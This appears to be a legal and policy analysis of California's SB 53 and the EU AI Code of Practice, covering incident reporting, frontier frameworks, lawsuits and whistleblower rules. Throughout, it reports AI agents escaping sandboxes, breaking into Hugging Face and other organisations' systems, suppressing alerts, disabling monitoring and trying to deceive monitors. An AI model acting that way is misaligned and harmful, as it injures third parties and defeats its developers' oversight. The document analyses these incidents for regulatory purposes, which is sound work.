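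The exception for evaluations probably does not help OpenAI. It covers only evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer, and OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking ability. Arnold and Llerena also think the element is arguably met. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the exception more broadly, reporting that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running.

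The hardest element to assess is whether the incident materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena argue that the attack caused limited financial harm and no physical injury, so it was far from a catastrophe. They add that nearly every improvement in a model's capabilities increases the potential consequences of what it does. However, SB 53's list of catastrophic conduct includes both unsupervised cyberattacks and evading a developer's control, and these agents did both. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that OpenAI itself called the attack a "warning shot". OpenAI could reasonably have concluded in July that it did not have to report, but that conclusion was much harder to defend by September.

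Anthropic's breaches are simpler to assess under SB 53. A model that believes it is still in an authorised exercise is not deceiving its developer, and using a connection the company left open by mistake does not require subverting any controls.

### What the EU rules required

The Hugging Face attack was a serious cybersecurity breach in the ordinary sense. By 21 July, OpenAI knew its models were involved, so its initial report to the AI Office was due by 26 July.

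OpenAI had already released one of the two models, GPT-5.6 Sol. If it was on the EU market, the Code covers it, because the Code applies throughout a model's lifecycle and treats versions with few or no safeguards as part of the same model. OpenAI could object that the other model was unreleased, and that the AI Act may not cover a model used only inside the company.

The deadline could have been earlier. Mission Local reports that OpenAI detected irregular activity in May, and that the outside investigators agreed not to examine how effectively the company had investigated. If OpenAI knew then that its agents were bypassing its security, it may have had a separate breach to report. The Attorney General alleges that the company ignored or missed signs of escape, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

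For Anthropic, the main uncertainty is whether the breaches were serious, a term the Code does not define. The models used basic techniques and reached no customer data, which suggests the harm was limited. But they entered the systems of three organisations without permission, and one of the three might have been a power company or a hospital. The five days started when Anthropic discovered the breaches during its review, so any report was due by 4 August at the latest. The Code lets a signatory combine similar incidents that occur within the reporting period, so one report might have covered all three.

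The legal objection about Article 3(49) matters more here than it does for stolen weights. Neither company reported a death, an injury or lasting damage to infrastructure. KQED noted in July that it was unclear whether the attackers had taken data belonging to Hugging Face's customers or partners. If they took personal data, that could infringe rights protected by EU law. Otherwise, the duty to report depends mainly on whether the Code's cybersecurity category applies by itself.

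Press and legislative accounts do not document a report to OES or the AI Office about either incident. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had been in contact with law enforcement and other government authorities, but KQED's account does not name them. Anthropic's representative said the company had notified the affected organisations and its partners. Reports to both offices are confidential, so the companies may have filed reports that were not made public. The AI Office later asked both companies about their safety incidents, which suggests that it lacked a full account.

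California's Attorney General sued OpenAI in November under laws older than SB 53. CBS News reports that the case rests on public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, and the news coverage mentions no claim under SB 53. OpenAI responded that the suit singled it out over a challenge that every major lab has identified.

### Whether California's definition is too narrow

An OES spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". The aim is sensible, because an office that receives a report on every failed test will struggle to find the dangerous incidents. But a definition that leaves out an autonomous attack on another company is too narrow.

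Arnold and Llerena make the best argument for changing SB 53's reporting rules. A developer often can't tell whether a model was deceptive, or whether an incident shows increased risk, until someone investigates. Under SB 53 these facts determine whether the developer must report at all, so the state may never get the information it needs to find out. Arnold and Llerena would require reports of model theft and loss of control even when no harm results, and of unexpected events that reveal advanced capabilities or failed safeguards. Reports to OES can be very short, so covering more incidents would add little work for developers.

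Voluntary disclosure has filled some of the gap. On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for disclosing incidents, promising to lean towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain", according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. But Reuters also reports that AI companies have often disclosed breakouts weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them.

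OpenAI now wants a stricter law as well. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company asked the state to require monitoring, during training and evaluation, for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. This would cover the Hugging Face attack and probably Anthropic's breaches. But the state would learn nothing from monitoring alone, so the amendment would also need a duty to report such conduct. The amendment would not cover the theft of a company's own model.

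### California's federal equivalence rule

SB 53 lets OES accept compliance with a federal rule in place of the state law's incident reporting requirements. OES must first adopt a regulation designating a federal law, regulation or guidance document. The federal text must have reporting standards that are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and it must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. It doesn't have to require reports to California.

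A developer that wants to follow a designated federal standard declares its intention to OES. It then complies with SB 53's incident section to the extent that it meets the federal standard. Falling short of that standard also breaches California law, so even voluntary federal guidance could become binding on a developer that opts in. The developer can withdraw its declaration, and OES must revoke the designation if the federal text no longer qualifies.

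The Cal OES page mentions no designated rule. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, it would be an obvious candidate for designation. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the act's incident-reporting duty would apply to small frontier developers as well as large ones. If the final act left stricter state laws in force, as Trahan's outline proposes, designation could spare developers from reporting the same incident to both federal and California authorities.

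Under SB 53, OES cannot designate EU rules such as the Code because they are not federal, even though the Code sets shorter deadlines for several kinds of incident and requires far more detailed reports. The legislature would have to amend the statute to allow it.

### One procedure for both regimes

A company covered by both regimes can still use one internal procedure if that procedure meets the earliest deadline that might apply. Suppose the company learns at 9 a.m. on Monday 3 May 2027 that an agent in an internal test has escaped the company's control and broken into the network of a hospital in Lyon. One patient has been injured and others are in danger.

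| When | What the company does | Duty it meets |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 3 May, 9 a.m. | Stops the agent, preserves the logs and records when it learned of its model's role | Starts both sets of deadlines |
| By Tuesday 4 May, 9 a.m. | Warns the hospital and the French emergency authorities | SB 53's 24-hour notice |
| By Wednesday 5 May | Sends the AI Office an initial report and marks what it does not yet know | The Code's two-day deadline |
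| The same day | Files a short report through the OES portal | SB 53's 15-day deadline, which would otherwise be 18 May |
| By Wednesday 2 June, then every four weeks | Updates the AI Office and amends the OES report if the facts have changed | The Code's intermediate reports |
| Within 60 days of resolving the incident | Sends the AI Office a final report with the root cause | The Code's final report |

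The company can file with OES on the second day and amend its report later. It should label its early conclusions as provisional because SB 53 bans misleading statements. The second day also falls within New York's 72-hour deadline. Arnold and Llerena note that New York and Illinois define critical safety incidents the same way California does, so one analysis can serve all three states.

The procedure should also cover incidents at outside testers. The *Oversight letter to OpenAI* from Rep. Casar's office describes two unsanctioned actions by agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, and a separate incident that the evaluator Irregular identified. A developer may not know about such an event until the tester reports it, so its contracts should require testers to report anything unexpected within hours. The developer should also name someone who can file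 a report at the weekend.

For the hospital attack, the company must write two reports, because an EU report does not satisfy SB 53. The report to OES must explain why the incident meets California's definition and whether it involved internal use, neither of which is on the Code's list. The report to the AI Office must include the chain of events and, later, the root cause. The company could attach the same factual account to both, but OES can pass its copy to other parts of government, so lawyers will probably prefer to send California only the short statement that the statute requires.

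## Liability for a published framework, and how developers have responded

Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must follow the framework it publishes or risk a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Signatories to the Code must follow their frameworks too, but the AI Office also judges whether those frameworks are adequate, so a company can follow its EU framework fully and still fall short because it committed to too little. Developers therefore have a reason to commit to less in a California framework than in an EU one. Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a document for regulators and kept a separate voluntary policy.

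### How SB 53 binds a developer to its own text

In AGORA's copy of SB 53, a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. A developer that fails to comply can face a civil penalty, and the penalty clause does not mention intent or negligence. If a company promises to repeat its biology tests every three months and misses a round because two testers resigned, it has failed to comply. The reason would affect only the size of the penalty, which depends on the violation's severity.

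SB 53 also bars every frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about how they implement or comply with their frameworks. Neither rule is limited to the framework document, so a company could break either one in a blog post, a system card or an interview with its chief executive.

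A developer has a defence if the statement was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. If an executive sincerely repeats a claim without checking it, the statement may not count as reasonable.

The good-faith defence covers only statements. If a company misreads an ambiguous sentence in its framework, leaves out a safeguard and then announces that it complied, good faith may excuse the announcement but does not excuse the missing safeguard. The company would have to persuade a court that its reading was right. SB 53 requires courts to construe the act liberally, but it has no rule for construing a document that a company wrote, or for deciding who benefits when that document is unclear.

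A developer that cannot keep a promise in its framework can change it, but must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. It could therefore drop a safeguard on the day it launches a model and explain the change a month later. But its transparency report is due at launch and must summarise the steps it took under the framework. A report that claimed compliance without mentioning that the framework had just changed could well be misleading.

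SB 53 also makes a narrow exception where complying with it would strictly conflict with a developer's contract with a federal body. If a defence contract required a model without a safeguard that the developer's framework promises, the contract would prevail.

### How the Code checks adherence

A signatory also records its own lapses in its yearly framework assessment and writes a remediation plan for any that may recur. The Code therefore treats a lapse mainly as something for the company to find and fix.

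The Commission's power to fine comes from Article 101 of the AI Act, which covers providers that infringe the Act intentionally or negligently. A signatory to the Code that found that it had missed a test and fixed the cause has a better defence against a charge of negligence than one that never checked.

The adherence record creates a legal risk in California, however, because the Attorney General can subpoena documents and SB 53 does not shield a company's list of its own lapses. If one text serves as both the EU and the California framework, an honest assessment written for the EU comes close to an admission of liability in California. The company can't avoid this by keeping a vaguer record, because the Code requires it to give instances of its lapses and the reasons for them.

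The EU rule on false statements has a different scope. The relevant clause of Article 101 covers incorrect, incomplete or misleading information that a provider supplies in response to a formal request from the Commission. It applies to an incomplete answer to the AI Office, even if the public never sees it, but not to exaggerated claims in a blog post.

Weakening a framework is also harder in the EU than in California. The AI Office receives the new text within five business days and can ask whether the framework is still state of the art and whether the company can still justify the risks it accepts. In California, a weaker framework that covers the ten required topics is lawful if the company publishes the change on time, justifies it and does not mislead anyone about it.

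### Does European detail become a Californian promise?

The Code requires safety margins, reasons and other details that SB 53 does not. Once a company publishes those details in its California framework, the Attorney General can try to enforce them, so the company has a reason to keep separate documents for the EU and California.

OpenAI, for example, designates its *Frontier Governance Framework* as its California framework and, in the same document, commits to keeping it "state-of-the-art". That is the Code's standard for EU frameworks, and SB 53 has no equivalent. OpenAI has arguably allowed California to hold it to a quality standard that the legislature never enacted. The company could reply that it meant the term only in its European sense, but the sentence containing the commitment covers both regimes.

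The document contains other commitments that go beyond SB 53. OpenAI promises to withhold a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels until it has added enough safeguards, to record why it considers the risks acceptable, and to present material updates to the board of its Irish subsidiary. If it failed to present an update to that board, California's Attorney General could in theory seek a penalty.

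One limit to the argument for separate documents is that SB 53 defines a frontier AI framework as protocols for managing catastrophic risk. A promise about election manipulation therefore probably falls outside the framework, even if it appears in the same file. OpenAI would find this harder to argue because it uses "systemic" risk to mean both the EU's systemic risks and California's catastrophic risks, so a court can't easily separate the European part of its promise to mitigate systemic risks.

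Careful wording also limits a developer's exposure to liability. OpenAI restricts its six-monthly review of Model Reports to models covered by the AI Act, and it mentions remediation plans only in connection with the Code. Other commitments are hard to breach because they cover only what OpenAI "may" do, such as seek input from outside experts or run lighter evaluations from time to time.

This wording would be risky in a full EU framework, because the Code requires trigger points for lighter evaluations and usually requires outside evaluators. OpenAI avoids this problem by presenting the document as only the public summary of its EU framework. The commitments need to be firmer in the full text, which the AI Office is entitled to see.

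An annex written only for the AI Office would not be part of the California framework, so the Attorney General could not enforce it as such. Redacting a passage from the California framework would not have the same effect, because the passage would still be part of the framework.

### The cost of several texts

If a company writes separate frameworks for the EU and California, the two can contradict each other. For example, the EU framework might require extra safeguards once a model solves half of a set of eight-hour hacking tasks, while the California framework requires them only once it solves half of a set of 40-hour tasks. If a new model passed the first threshold but not the second, the company would tell the AI Office that the model had reached the level requiring extra safeguards and tell the public that it had not.

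Each statement accurately describes its own document, but the public one might mislead readers about the risk. The company's Model Report would be the Attorney General's best evidence of that. The AI Office can also read the public statement and might ask why safeguards the company considers necessary in Europe are optional elsewhere.

Several documents are also harder to follow than one. OpenAI has at least three: its Preparedness Framework, the Frontier Governance Framework and the full EU framework. When one changes, someone has to check that the others still agree with it, because an engineer deciding whether a test result stops a launch needs one answer.

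Liability is therefore a good reason to put forecasts, detailed reasoning and sensitive test methods in an annex for the AI Office, but not to set different thresholds. The benefit of publishing less may also be temporary, because the Carnegie report by Ziosi and others lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California makes as it implements the law. If the state asks for more detail, developers with deliberately thin frameworks will have to rewrite them.

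### Anthropic's compliance framework and voluntary policy

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, 13 days before SB 53 took effect. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that Anthropic was the first major AI company to set out such a plan. The plan covers cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, and loss of control, and describes how the company would respond to a safety incident. Anthropic had supported SB 53 partly because the law lets developers decide how to implement their safety measures.

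Anthropic's later descriptions of the framework add harmful manipulation, a risk that only the Code requires developers to cover, so the company apparently uses the document for its European duties too.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) remains voluntary and is separate from its California compliance framework. Two recent system cards each have a chapter on the RSP but none on the compliance framework, so much of the company's public reasoning about risk is organised around the voluntary policy. Breaking a promise that appeared only in the RSP would not in itself breach the framework, but Anthropic could still be liable if it had misled people about the promise.

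### OpenAI's governance framework and Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026, almost five months after SB 53 took effect. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach, including for practices that go beyond the law. The newer framework sets out parts of that approach for regulators.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework names SB 53, the AI Act and the Code, along with the ISO 42001 standard and NIST's risk management framework. It covers all four of the Code's specified risks. It also counts murder, assault, extortion and theft committed autonomously by a model as loss of control, so it covers the crimes on California's list that the Code does not name.

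OpenAI sets three tiers each for cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control, though it calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory. It sets none for harmful manipulation, saying that monitoring after release may deal with influence operations better than testing before release. That is reasonable, but the Code requires measurable tiers for manipulation. If the full EU framework has none either, OpenAI will struggle to show that it meets Measure 4.1.

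OpenAI's text is narrower than SB 53 in two places. It refers to more than 50 "fatalities", whereas the statute counts deaths and serious injuries. OpenAI gives the figure as an example of severe harm, so the text doesn't strictly exclude an attack that kills ten people and seriously injures 200, but staff who use the figure as a test could overlook such an attack.

OpenAI's document also differs from SB 53 on internal use. OpenAI applies the document's risk processes to internal models "in some cases", to address the risk of models circumventing oversight. SB 53 requires the framework to cover catastrophic risk from internal use generally. For example, an employee who used an unreleased model to design a pathogen would create a catastrophic risk even if the model had not evaded oversight.

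| | Anthropic's compliance framework | OpenAI's governance framework |
|---|---|---|
| Published | December 2025 | May 2026 |
| Laws | SB 53 and other frontier AI rules | SB 53, the AI Act and the Code |
| Risks | Cyber offence, CBRN, sabotage and loss of control; also harmful manipulation by July 2026 | Cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation, loss of control |
| One text for both regimes? | Apparently used for both | California framework in full, but only a public summary of the EU framework |
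| Voluntary policy | Responsible Scaling Policy | Preparedness Framework |

### Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta

Google and xAI have also signed the Safety and Security chapter, so they are in much the same legal position as Anthropic and OpenAI. Google DeepMind's framework already included harmful manipulation in 2025, which put it closer to the Code's list of risks than to SB 53's.

Meta has not signed the Code, so it has less reason to use its format. It can write a framework for California and separately explain to the Commission how it meets Article 55. A contradiction between the two could still cause trouble for Meta, because the Commission can read the California framework.

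Each of these companies must also decide whether to use an existing voluntary policy as its California framework. If it does, commitments it made for its reputation become enforceable.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

The first public allegation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. In the system card, OpenAI treated the model as "High" capability in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the first launch to receive that rating. OpenAI applied the rating as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold.

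The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had then broken its own framework by releasing the model without the required safeguards. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, the framework required special safeguards for models with high cyber risk, to stop them from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities.

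OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with SB 53. It argued that the safeguards apply only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. Its tests had indicated, and its internal Safety Advisory Group had concluded, that the model lacked this ability. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified it in the safety report that accompanied the model.

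The Midas Project answered that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier and weaker model had ranked first on benchmarks for completing tasks unaided. OpenAI acknowledges that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on proxy tests. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, disputed the claim of ambiguity.

A court would first have to decide whether the Preparedness Framework was OpenAI's California framework at the time. The Midas Project assumes that it was. The Frontier Governance Framework did not exist until May, and OpenAI's reported defence was about what the Preparedness Framework meant.

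If the Preparedness Framework was binding, OpenAI's good faith would protect its public claim of compliance but would not excuse a missing safeguard. The clarification might not help much either. If it changed the rule, OpenAI arguably should have published it as a modification of the framework and justified it. If it only explained the rule, the original wording has to support that explanation.

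OpenAI's position has some merit on the facts. It gave the model a high rating as a precaution, and a strict reading would attach extra legal duties to that rating. A less careful company could have rated the same model lower and avoided those duties. The better response is to draft a clear rule before launch that specifies, for instance, which safeguards apply to a precautionary rating.

The complaint has not produced a public ruling. The Attorney General's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the law but could not confirm or deny an investigation. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said SB 53 sets a low bar because it lets a company choose and change its own plan, as long as the company follows the plan and doesn't lie about it. The dispute shows that even these requirements can be hard to enforce when the company writes the rules, interprets them and runs the tests.

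### The dispute over OpenAI's "Critical" threshold

A second allegation followed the Hugging Face attack in July. Nolan (2026) reported that several experts believed the OpenAI models involved had reached "Critical", the highest level in the company's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had promised to halt further development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

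A model can reach the cyber threshold in two ways. It can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems without human help, or it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. The models had used at least one previously unknown vulnerability and had worked for days without direction. Johnston thought that, on a plain reading, they met the threshold, but he pointed out that the flaws they found may not have included the most severe kind, such as one that gives an attacker control of an operating system's core.

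OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions about the threshold. It said it was reviewing the incident with external advisers and would publish a technical report.

By July OpenAI had its two-document system, which changes the legal analysis. The promise to halt development is in the Preparedness Framework, which Nolan describes as voluntary. The Frontier Governance Framework has a third cyber tier defined almost the same way as its counterpart in the Preparedness Framework, but no equivalent promise to halt. It allows OpenAI to approve continued development and internal use where the remaining risk is acceptable, so the company has more discretion under the document that binds it.

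However, the two documents are not completely separate. OpenAI writes in the newer one that the two frameworks "together describe" its practices, and refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for detail on how it governs deployment. The Attorney General could argue that the newer document incorporates at least that appendix. The argument is weaker for the promise to halt, which OpenAI did not specifically incorporate.

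A voluntary policy also carries some legal risk. The ban on misleading statements applies to both documents, because a promise to halt development is a statement about managing catastrophic risk. Breaking the promise would not by itself prove that it was misleading when OpenAI made it. But if the company continued to advertise the promise after deciding to break it, it would have difficulty claiming good faith.

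### Enforcement by the Commission

In August 2026 the Commission issued binding information requests, its only known formal step on severe risk. The requests let the AI Office compare a company's answers with its framework and Model Reports, but they are not findings of breach. A company can be fined for an incomplete answer even if its safety work was adequate.

The AI Office can ask a signatory for its latest framework assessment and see which lapses the company has admitted. SB 53 requires no such record, so California's Attorney General has to find evidence of a breach through investigations, leaks or public statements.

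### Enforcement by California's Attorney General

Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta was building an AI accountability programme in February. His office was also investigating xAI over sexual images that its chatbot Grok generated of people without their consent. That conduct falls outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk.

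Rob Bonta turned his attention to severe risk after the Hugging Face attack. The Los Angeles Times reports that he announced a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena. Cheng (2026), in *Rob Bonta*, quotes him as saying at a conference on 30 September that his office was looking "very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic.

On 16 November, California's Attorney General sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. He alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The reported claims rest on public nuisance and the Unfair Competition Law, not on SB 53.

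The available remedies may explain the choice. Bonta wants a court order that would make OpenAI change its practices and give up the profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The order would require monitoring systems and secure testing environments, and he is also seeking $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). For a breach of a framework, SB 53 provides only a civil penalty of up to $1 million, equal to 400 violations at $2,500. It does not let the Attorney General ask a court to order changes to a company's testing.

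Part of the lawsuit still resembles a claim under SB 53. Bonta calls OpenAI's promises about safety and security deceptive, and contrasts them with models that cheat on tasks and try to deceive their monitors. He also cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents deployed inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework singles out circumvented oversight as the risk from internal use. If the company did not assess and mitigate that risk as it promised, the Attorney General could have a claim that it failed to comply with the framework.

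He could probably bring that claim as well as the present ones, because the duties in SB 53 add to those in other laws. A breach of SB 53 might also count as an unlawful business practice under the Unfair Competition Law, which would make a court order possible. No court has yet ruled on using the two laws together in this way.

In its defence, OpenAI cites its stronger safeguards and the technical and independent reports it published, and says it has engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office.

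The two sides also disagree about the information OpenAI provided. According to the complaint, as quoted in CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026), OpenAI responded to the subpoenas with public material, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. If that is accurate, the Attorney General sued without a full list of the incidents the company knew about. Such gaps make it especially hard to prove that a company broke its own framework, because the company holds most of the evidence.

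### Whistleblowers

Employees may therefore be the most likely source of evidence that a company has broken its framework. In AGORA's copy, SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against a "covered employee" who reports a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act. A broken framework promise counts as a violation, so an employee who reports one does not have to show that anyone was in danger. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the promise was broken, and is still protected if that belief turns out to be wrong.

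Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A member of the biology testing team clearly qualifies, but a salesperson who sees an alarming email probably does not. California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, still protects other employees who report violations. The word "employee" may exclude independent contractors, who do a good deal of model testing.

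SB 53 protects an employee's disclosures to the Attorney General, federal authorities, the employee's superiors and covered colleagues with power to investigate or correct the problem, but not to OES or the press. An employee who suspects that a summary to OES is false should therefore go to the Attorney General.

Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel for employees. They must give the employee who filed a report monthly updates on the investigation, and share reports every quarter with officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. The statute imposes the anonymous channel only on large developers, although National Law Review's *Client Alert* (2026) describes internal reporting mechanisms as a duty of all frontier developers. All frontier developers must tell covered employees about their rights.

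As National Law Review notes, private parties cannot sue over a breach of the framework, but a whistleblower can sue over retaliation. The employee must show that the protected report was probably a contributing factor in a dismissal, for example. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. A court can also order temporary relief and award legal fees to an employee who wins.

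In the EU, Article 87 of the AI Act applies the Whistleblower Directive to reports of infringements of the Act. The directive protects a wider group than SB 53, including contractors and job applicants, and in some circumstances people who go public. Under Measure 8.3 of the Code, on risk culture, signatories can also point to telling workers about the company's whistleblower policy every year and not retaliating against those who inform the authorities about systemic risks.

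A report that a signatory has ignored its framework needs more explanation in the EU than in California, because the directive covers infringements of the Act, and the framework is only evidence of compliance. A tester in Dublin should explain how the missed step affects the company's duties under Article 55, while a tester in San Francisco can just identify the promise and show reasonable cause to believe that the company broke it.
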